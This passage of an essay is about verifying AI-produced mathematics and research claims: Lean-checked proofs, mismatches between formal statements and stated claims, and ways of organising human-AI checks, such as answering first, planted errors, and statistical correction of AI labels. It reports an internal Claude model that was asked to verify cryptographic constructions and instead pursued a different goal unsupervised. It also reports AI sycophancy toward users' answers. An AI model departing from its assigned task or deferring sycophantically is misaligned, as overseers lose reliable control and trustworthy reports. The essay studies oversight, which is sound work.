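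In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in the proof assistant Coq. Mathematicians no longer had to trust programs written specially for that theorem, only Coq's kernel, which had been used to check many other proofs.

### Two results from October 2026

In 1991 Christopher Sogge conjectured that a wave can focus very strongly only for a short time. Mathematicians had proved this "local smoothing" conjecture in two dimensions by 2019. Yang (2026), writing for the Chinese news site DoNews, reports that OpenAI's models proved it in every dimension on 18 October 2026 and produced a version for the proof checker Lean the next day. OpenAI then consulted outside experts and, on their advice, published the models' own proof directly, together with the Lean version.

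In this case the models supplied both the argument and its translation, and Lean confirmed that the formal statement follows. People had posed the question, proved earlier cases and decided how to release the answer, and they published the proof without rewriting it first. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes such manuscripts as "raw research data", and the company asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

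People did much more of the work on the other result, which concerns two standard computing problems. In 3SUM, a program must decide whether any three of $n$ given numbers add up to zero. In all-pairs shortest paths, it must find the length of the shortest route between every two points in a network of $n$ points. The textbook methods take about $n^2$ and $n^3$ steps, and much research relied on the assumption that no method could have a smaller exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refutes this assumption for both problems, with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995.

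This claim is about what happens as $n$ grows without limit, so it needs a proof. Timing a program could not have confirmed it, because for a million numbers $n^2$ is only about 1 per cent larger than $n^{1.9992}$, and the constant factor the result allows could easily outweigh that difference.

An Anthropic employee asked an internal Claude model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions. In a session with no human input, the model instead found a fast algorithm for the problem whose difficulty was supposed to make them secure. Anthropic shared the algorithm with Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who had tried similar approaches without success.

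Two people kept the central algorithm that Claude had discovered but presented it differently. They replaced Claude's way of connecting it to the better-known problems with connections that researchers had already published. They also showed how to avoid random choices in one of those connections and developed a version that answers queries one at a time. Claude helped them check mathematical details.

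After the paper was finished, an Anthropic model certified its main results in Lean, along with all the earlier results they depend on. The list of certified theorems doesn't include the versions for real numbers, so readers still rely on the written argument for those. Readers also need to compare the certified results with the printed ones. For shortest paths, the exponent certified in Lean is 2.99942, whereas the abstract gives 2.9995. The Lean proof covers the printed claim because a smaller exponent is a stronger result, but somebody has to notice the difference and work that out.

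Formalising a follow-up paper, *Thin matrix products up to D <= N^0.172* (2026), in Lean also exposed three errors in the draft. One concerned a factor of 2, and the other two were missing conditions needed to exclude very small cases. A human referee might well overlook such errors. But the formalisation leaves out the running times, so it doesn't verify the paper's claims about how fast the algorithms are.

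### How the Riemann proof passed in a day

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is the claim that all the zeros of a certain function lie on one line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. It implies a sharp limit on how irregularly the prime numbers can be distributed. On 20 November 2026 the number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean code. It came with a four-page note but no paper, according to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge says that he guided the search and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

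One day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Its volunteers had checked four things:

1. **The statement.** Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
2. **The code.** Dozens of people compiled the library on their own machines and got the same raw proof file.
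3. **The match.** Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file that used none of Alpöge's code. Two independent tools confirmed that his theorem was exactly that statement.
4. **The proof.** Several kernels accepted the raw file, including Lean's own, con-leche and its translation, and others that third parties had written in different programming languages. The raw file contains no running code, so nothing hidden in the original library could interfere with them.

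The first check was as important as the kernels, and people had done most of it before there was any proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how they formalised the theory and stated the hypothesis, 16 months before Alpöge's announcement, so they could not have shaped the statement to suit his proof. The statement is also short. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code, shows that two files contain all of the library's claims, and the other 175,185 only support them. A reader who wants to know what Alpöge proved can ignore nearly all of the 17 million lines, though she needs Mathlib's definitions.

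Mathematicians did not learn from any of this why the hypothesis is true. The same had happened in October with OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reported the day after the proof's release that it had a Lean certificate but that apparently no human had understood it yet. In Hila's terms, mathematicians then had the result by reliable transmission, but they would not have reflective knowledge of it until somebody could follow the argument.

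### Did Lean prove what the author meant?

Anyone who relies on a Lean proof has to compare its formal statement with the claim they care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance. In this version, $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ when $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ are natural numbers and $n$ is at least 3. But 0 is a natural number in Lean, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false.

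If a mistake in the formal statement makes it false, nobody can complete a proof, and the failure might lead them to the mistake. For example, if someone defining a prime in Lean forgets to allow divisibility by 1, no number is prime, because 1 divides everything, and the theorem that every number greater than 1 has a prime factor becomes unprovable. Other mistakes make a theorem easier. If they shorten the definition to "a number greater than 1", the kernel will accept a one-line proof of the same theorem, because every number divides itself. A finished proof is therefore good evidence against mistakes that make the statement false, but not against mistakes that make it trivial.

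This helps explain an odd situation that the post on Xena describes. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable for the list itself. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. The proof is weaker evidence for any definition that determines which groups the list has to cover.

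Sometimes the formal statement isn't meant to match the paper's main theorem. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean file covers only a corollary. A reader who sees "checked in Lean" beside the paper could easily think that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture itself.

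*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) distinguishes three things that a reader can confuse. The *claim* is what the author says, the *artefact* is the formal statement, script or model that somebody runs, and the *verdict* is what the tool reports. A good tool makes the step from artefact to verdict reliable, but it doesn't check whether the artefact correctly represents the claim.

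One test of an AI-run checking procedure used the claim that the largest value of $f(x) = xe^{-x}$, for $x$ of 0 or more, is 0.37. The largest value is $1/e$, or about 0.36788, at $x = 1$. Before running any tool, the procedure identified "0.37" as ambiguous and split the claim into two readings. On the first, the maximum is exactly 37/100, which Lean proved false. On the second, the maximum rounds to 0.37, so it lies between 0.365 and 0.375, which Lean proved true. The algebra program Wolfram Language agreed on both. A third tool, MATLAB, found the value $1/e$ but couldn't prove that it was the maximum. Without the split, an AI could have reported either a proof or a refutation, depending on which reading it had silently chosen.

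Other mismatches are harder to see. Eigner and colleagues cite several examples from earlier work by Bastounis and colleagues. In one, a formal estimate used $m+5$ derivatives where the author's used $m+4$. In another, the translation used "prime" instead of "odd" and still compiled. Lean also assigns 0 as the lowest value of an empty set of real numbers, so a quantity that doesn't exist can seem to have a value.

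Bastounis and colleagues proved that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, or always tell when a translation is unfaithful. Eigner and colleagues conclude that a person has to stay involved. That doesn't follow from the theorem alone, since nobody has shown that people succeed on the texts where every program fails. The 0.37 example gives a better reason, because there is no right answer for a program or another person to find until the author says whether she meant an exact or a rounded value.

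Eigner and colleagues also seem to go too far in holding that agreement between AI systems is never evidence of a faithful translation. Their reason is that systems that misread a claim in the same way will agree. But if two models translate the author's text without seeing each other's versions, and Lean proves the versions equivalent, a mistake made by only one model would probably have shown up, though a shared misreading would not. In the 0.37 example, a single AI wrote the code for all three tools, and Eigner and colleagues acknowledge that it could have made the same misreading three times.

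The risk is greatest when copies of one model do the comparing. In October OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. According to Anthropic's paper, as quoted in Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), AI models compared the Lean proof with the printed one, and other instances of the same models had reviewed the Lean proof. The article also reports that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than the one OpenAI announced. Running either proof through more kernels would not show whether the formal statement matches the announced theorem, because every kernel would check the same formal statement.

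### What a program can check outside mathematics

Lean could confirm the subtraction in the officer's case for speed cameras, but like a spreadsheet it would miss the flaw in her draft, because no proof checker can determine how many crashes there would have been without the cameras.

Statistical software has the same limit. Eigner and colleagues describe a second procedure, in which two separately written statistics systems run the same analysis plan on the same data and compare their results number by number. If the results match, the calculation is almost certainly right for that plan. But they could also match if the plan used the wrong test or left out the wrong patients.

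For most empirical claims, a program can give exact answers only to narrow questions about the evidence, such as whether a cited paper exists, whether its date is right, whether the journal has retracted it and whether a quoted sentence appears in it word for word. People sometimes ask a language model these questions, but looking up the answers is better because it doesn't rely on the model's recall.

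Suppose the officer's report has 40 citations. Four are to papers that don't exist, six are to real papers that don't support her claims, and 30 are sound. A program that looks up each paper will reject the four invented ones and pass the other 36, so the share of bad citations falls from 25 to about 17 per cent. She can rule out any citation that fails, but when one passes she knows only that the paper exists.

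One of the six might quote a real study's finding that "crashes fell by 30 per cent at junctions with cameras". The program finds those exact words on the page and passes the quotation, even though the next sentence reports that crashes fell by 29 per cent at junctions without cameras.

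## Which ways of organising the checks keep them informative?

A program that looks up quotations doesn't check the sentence after the quotation, so the officer or the AI has to read it. How informative their check is depends partly on who answers first, what each can see, and whether anyone measures the mistakes they both miss.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

An AI's answer can't anchor a person's if she writes hers down before seeing it. Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, propose this for accountants. The accountant would record an estimate, read the AI's output with links to its sources, check the evidence and then write a conclusion. They haven't tested whether this improves judgment, and they warn that an accountant's own first mistake can become an anchor.

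Experiments on whether people should give their own answer before seeing the AI's have had mixed results. *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of clinical imaging, found a higher risk of anchoring when people saw the AI's findings from the start. But *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, tested 70 doctors and found no clear benefit from answering first. Doctors who saw the AI's diagnoses first scored 85 per cent, and those who gave their own first scored 82 per cent, a difference that could be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher. The AI alone averaged 87 per cent, so doctors in this trial generally gained by letting it influence them.

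In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked 86 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. They had help from an AI that was right 92.5 per cent of the time. The AI's answer appeared either alongside the photographs or after the person had decided, and in the second case only if it differed from the person's answer. The table converts the results into errors per 1,000 pairs.

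| Kind of error | AI's answer shown at once | Person decides first |
|---|---|---|
| Person rejects the AI's right answer | 56 | 40 |
| Person sees the AI's wrong answer and accepts it | 21 | 9 |
| Person makes the AI's mistake unprompted | – | 19 |
| Total | 77 | 68 |

The difference between the totals could be due to chance. People who decided first gave in to the AI's wrong answers less often, but they had already made the same mistake on about a quarter of the pairs that the AI got wrong. In those cases, the screen showed nothing, so they had no reason to look again.

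Over all the pairs, people who decided before seeing the AI's answer rejected right answers less often than people who saw it at once. Kokje and colleagues nevertheless conclude that delaying advice makes people reject more good advice. People who decided first did reject 41 per cent of the right advice they saw, but they saw right advice only on pairs they had already got wrong.

Another option is to hide the AI's answer from the person and bring in a second person when the first disagrees with the AI. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, simulated this procedure with more than 41,000 judgments from ten existing datasets. It was 4.45 points more accurate than people who saw the AI's advice, but it needed the second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset. The extra person makes this comparison somewhat unfair, but *The hybrid confirmation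 tree* (2026) found the same procedure up to 10 points more accurate than majority votes among people, with 28 to 44 per cent fewer human decisions.

The gain came from the cases where the AI was right, which made up 77 per cent of the total. When the AI was right and the first person wrong, the second person sided with the AI 71 per cent of the time, whereas people who saw the AI's advice adopted it only 34 per cent of the time. When the AI was wrong and the first person right, the second person backed the first only 47 per cent of the time, while people who saw the advice kept their right answer 80 per cent of the time. Across all the cases where the AI was wrong, the procedure did about 12 points worse than showing people the advice, so it is a poor choice for someone whose main worry is the AI's errors.

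People who answer before consulting an AI can also fail to stay independent of it. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five doctors who made their own diagnosis before consulting an AI ended up agreeing with it more than six who used it throughout. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which none of three ways of making people think before accepting an AI's recommendation reduced its influence.

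A better reason to answer before consulting the AI is that it leaves a record of the person's own judgment. Doctors did this in half the design of Everett and colleagues' trial, and after they consulted the AI, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The researchers could not have counted those 12 if the doctors had seen the AI's answer first.

### Hiding the person's answer from the AI

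An AI can anchor on a person's answer too, especially if it is sycophantic. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the doctors who answered first pasted their diagnoses into the AI along with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently, but in 48 per cent of a sample of these cases its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses. When the AI went first, this happened in 3 per cent of sampled cases. The sample had only 29 cases of each kind, and the researchers chose this analysis after the trial, but the gap is large. It suggests that a person who wants an independent opinion from an AI should withhold her answer rather than rely on telling the AI to ignore it.

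However, an AI can't find the flaw in a draft it hasn't seen. The officer could solve this by using two separate conversations. In the first, she would give the AI the crash counts, explain how the council chose the ten junctions, and ask what the figures show about the cameras. In the second, she would give it the draft without saying who wrote it or what she hopes to hear. Everett and colleagues didn't test this sequence, and it takes longer than asking once.

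The draft may still reveal her preference, since it argues that the cameras worked. Asking the reviewer to guess can test this. In *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China*, senior radiologists reviewed diagnostic material without knowing whether it came from an AI or a junior colleague. They identified the source correctly in 26.8 per cent of cases, got it wrong in 24.9 per cent and were unsure in the rest, so the blinding worked. The officer could ask the AI which conclusion the author wanted. If the draft makes that obvious, she could give the AI a second draft that argues the opposite and ask it to find the flaws in both.

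### Giving each party different evidence

Keeping the answers separate doesn't help if both parties have the same misleading evidence. Suppose a coin dealer and an AI both judge coins from photographs. Each accepts 10 per cent of the fakes, and their error correlation is 0.5. By the formula for false agreement, both accept 5.5 per cent of the fakes. Now suppose the dealer gets only a scale and a magnet, and the AI gets only a photograph of one side of each coin. Each accepts 15 per cent of the fakes, but the correlation drops to 0.1. Both then accept only 3.5 per cent, so together they catch more fakes even though each is less accurate.

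With the separation, the two parties disagree about 23 of every 100 fakes instead of 9, and somebody has to settle those disagreements. If having less evidence had raised each party's error rate to 20 per cent, they would both have accepted 5.6 per cent of the fakes, and the dealer would have gained nothing.

People and AI can also use different methods on the same evidence. Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, compared two ways of running social science studies with AI, in 280 complete runs. When a team of AI agents did everything, 72 per cent of the runs had a critical failure. The figure was 16 per cent when the same model did only the reasoning, fixed programs handled the data and calculated the estimates, and people made decisions at three points. This is strong evidence for the second arrangement as a whole, but it can't show how much of the improvement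 came from the programs and how much from the people.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which the AI's confidence was low. Showing them the AI's suggestions raised their accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI was right but produced no clear gain where it was wrong. This pattern didn't appear when people answered parts of each question without seeing the AI's answers.

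Checking an AI's output by a different method doesn't protect against bad data if both rely on the same dataset. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026) watched 22 people use an AI, a table of the underlying data and a charting tool to check the figures in an article. People mainly used charts to audit the AI's conclusions, and they trusted the AI more when several tools agreed. Because the AI, the table and the charts all drew on one dataset, their agreement was evidence that the AI had read the data correctly but not that the data were right.

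### Planting errors on purpose

Planting known errors lets the editor estimate how many false statements she and the AI have both missed, which she can't tell from the accepted statements alone. Suppose a colleague secretly adds 50 false statements to her next batch, and she and the AI catch 40 of them. They also catch 160 false statements that readers sent in. If they catch real errors at the same 80% rate as planted ones, readers sent in about 200 false statements, and about 40 remain undetected.

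That estimate is rough. With only 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 66 to 90 per cent, which leaves about 18 to 82 false statements in the batch. If the readers' mistakes are subtler than the colleague's, more false statements remain. The colleague also has to keep a list of the planted errors, or the ten that nobody caught will end up in the book.

*Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) turns this idea into a routine for testing an AI in chemistry teaching. The tester gives the AI a laboratory result she has verified and several copies with one fact changed, each in a new conversation. She first asks for a neutral evaluation, then says that a teaching assistant thinks something is wrong without saying what, and finally asks for a line-by-line audit.

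In a July 2026 pilot with the free version of ChatGPT, the AI detected three of five changes at the first request and the other two after the hint. Because the hint always came after a first request, the pilot can't show whether the AI needed the hint or just a second request. In one case it detected that the quantities were on the wrong scale but kept a conclusion based on the wrong numbers, so testers should score detection and correction separately.

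Lavinda scored the answers alone, knowing which versions were flawed. Three out of five is also compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. The pilot shows how to run the test but provides very little evidence of how good ChatGPT is. Nobody has yet shown that using the routine improves later work.

### Auditing agreements as well as disagreements

Planted errors show only whether a check catches the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, describe an AI that writes up a doctor's consultation and leaves out the instruction to seek emergency care if the patient's chest pain returns. A second AI grades the note against a list of criteria. If the list doesn't mention follow-up instructions, the note passes and no disagreement alerts anyone to the omission.

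They recommend that clinicians review a random sample of the cases the AI passed, and of the cases where the reviewers agreed, since both sides may have made the same mistake. The clinicians should not see the AI's verdict, because they could repeat its mistake and record the case as sound. In the mammogram experiment that Sánchez reviews, wrong suggestions badly misled even very experienced readers, although the suggestions came from a simulated system.

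Abou Mrad and colleagues don't report a trial of these recommendations, but other results show how much an audit could find. In the data that Berger and colleagues used, the AI was wrong in 23 per cent of cases, and the first person disagreed with it in only 13 per cent. So both were wrong in at least 10 per cent of all cases, or at least one in nine of those on which they agreed, and the tie-breaker never saw these errors.

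Auditing agreements is an inefficient way to correct mistakes. If the editor looked up 200 of her disagreements with the AI, she would find 200 mistakes. If she looked up 200 random agreements, she would find about 4 if her errors and the AI's were independent, or about 9 if the correlation between them were 0.4. The audit is worth doing because it lets her estimate how many of the agreements she doesn't look up are wrong. If she found no mistakes in 200, she could be fairly confident that fewer than about 1.5 per cent of the agreements were wrong.

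### Correcting a whole set of AI labels

A random sample can also correct the AI's labels as a group. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a method for this, prediction-powered inference, in *Science*. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) adapts it to AI judges.

Suppose a company wants to know what share of 10,000 answers from its help desk are faulty. An AI labels all of them and calls 30 per cent faulty. People then label 200 of the answers, chosen at random, without seeing the AI's labels. On those 200, the human labels average 5 points lower than the AI's, so the corrected estimate is 25 per cent. In general,

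$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j - f_j)$$

where $f$ is the AI's label (1 for faulty, 0 for sound), $y$ is the human label, $N$ is 10,000 and $n$ is 200. The first average covers every answer and the second covers only the sample. Because the sample is random, its average difference estimates the average difference over the whole set. Adding that to the AI's average gives an estimate of what people would have found if they had labelled everything. This works even if the AI is badly biased, as the sample measures the bias.

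The 200 human labels largely determine the uncertainty. Suppose the AI alone calls 20 of those 200 answers faulty, and people alone call another 10 faulty. The differences $y_j - f_j$ then have a standard deviation of about 0.38. Dividing by the square root of 200 gives a standard error of 2.7 points, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about 20 to 30 per cent. Having the AI label a million answers instead of 10,000 would hardly narrow the interval.

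The 200 human labels alone would have given an estimate of 25 per cent, plus or minus 6 points, so adding the AI's labels narrowed the margin only to 5.3 points. The AI's labels help because a sample that by chance has too many faulty answers will usually also have too many that the AI calls faulty, and the formula corrects for that. A more accurate AI would narrow the margin further. If it had disagreed with people about only ten answers, wrongly calling all ten faulty, the margin would have been 3 points.

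A refinement of the method gives the AI's labels a weight between 0 and 1, depending on how useful they are. The human labels are then worth

$$\frac{n}{1-r^2(1-n/N)}$$

labels without the AI, where $r$ is the correlation between the human and AI labels (not between their errors). In the example $r^2$ is about 0.4, so the 200 labels do the work of roughly 330. Arawjo suggests 0.4 as the minimum for the AI to be worth including, and considers an AI below 0.2 too poor to use.

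The statistical guarantee is that intervals made this way would contain the average human label for the whole set about 95 per cent of the time. It depends on several assumptions:

- The sample must be random. If people label only the answers that are easy to judge, the correction may be wrong for the others.
- The sample can't be too small. Arawjo's software gives no results with fewer than 15 human labels.
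- The human labels must be right. If another 8 per cent of the answers have a fault that neither people nor the AI notice, the true share is 33 per cent, which lies outside the interval, and nothing in the calculation reveals it.

The people must also label the answers before they see the AI's labels. If they copied its labels, the average difference would be zero and the estimate would go back to 30 per cent, with no apparent sampling error.

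Even when all the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers the share of faulty answers in the whole set, not any single answer. In the sample, people confirmed only 40 of the 60 answers that the AI called faulty. The company can't work out from the corrected figure of 25 per cent which answers outside the sample the AI has mislabelled, so it would be a mistake to discipline an employee because the AI called one of her answers faulty.

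Researchers often skip the correction when an AI's ratings closely match people's. Arawjo simulated comparisons between two equally good sets of answers and found that uncorrected AI ratings often showed a difference that wasn't there. For several measures of agreement on rating scales, these false differences were most common when agreement was between 0.8 and 0.9, which researchers describe as "almost perfect". This is probably because a consistent rater with a slight preference for, say, longer answers produces a small difference with so little noise that it looks real. With the correction and a random sample, the rate of false findings stayed close to the intended 5 per cent.

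### When time is short

All these safeguards take time, and some do harm when time is short. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) had 393 people read documents about a contaminated town and write an essay recommending what to do. Some could use a chatbot only in the first third of the time, some only in the last third, some throughout and some not at all. The table shows the average essay scores.

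| Chatbot available | With 10 minutes | With 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Throughout | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Last third | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| Never | 2.8 | 5.8 |

When people had ten minutes, those who had to start alone and got the chatbot late did worst. When they had 30 minutes, starting alone seemed to help, although the differences among the 30-minute groups could be due to chance. People who got the chatbot late also wrote less one-sided essays than those who never had it, and made about as many arguments. An accountant with 20 files to sign by five o'clock may therefore do worse if her firm makes her write her own estimate before she sees the AI's. Huang and colleagues also warn that compulsory checks can become a formality, and someone who types in any number to reach the next screen adds no independent evidence.

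Kokje and colleagues suggest delaying the AI's advice where mistakes are dangerous, as in passport control, and showing it at once where speed matters more. The editor could also save time by using the slow procedure on only some of the statements. Looking up all 2,000 in the town archive, at ten minutes each, would take her 333 hours. She could instead have the AI judge them all and spend 33 hours looking up a random 200 herself before seeing its verdicts. With those 200 answers, she could measure the AI's catch rate and estimate how many of the 2,000 statements are false. The sample would also include some of the mistakes she and the AI would both have made. She would still have to decide which of the other 1,800 statements to print.
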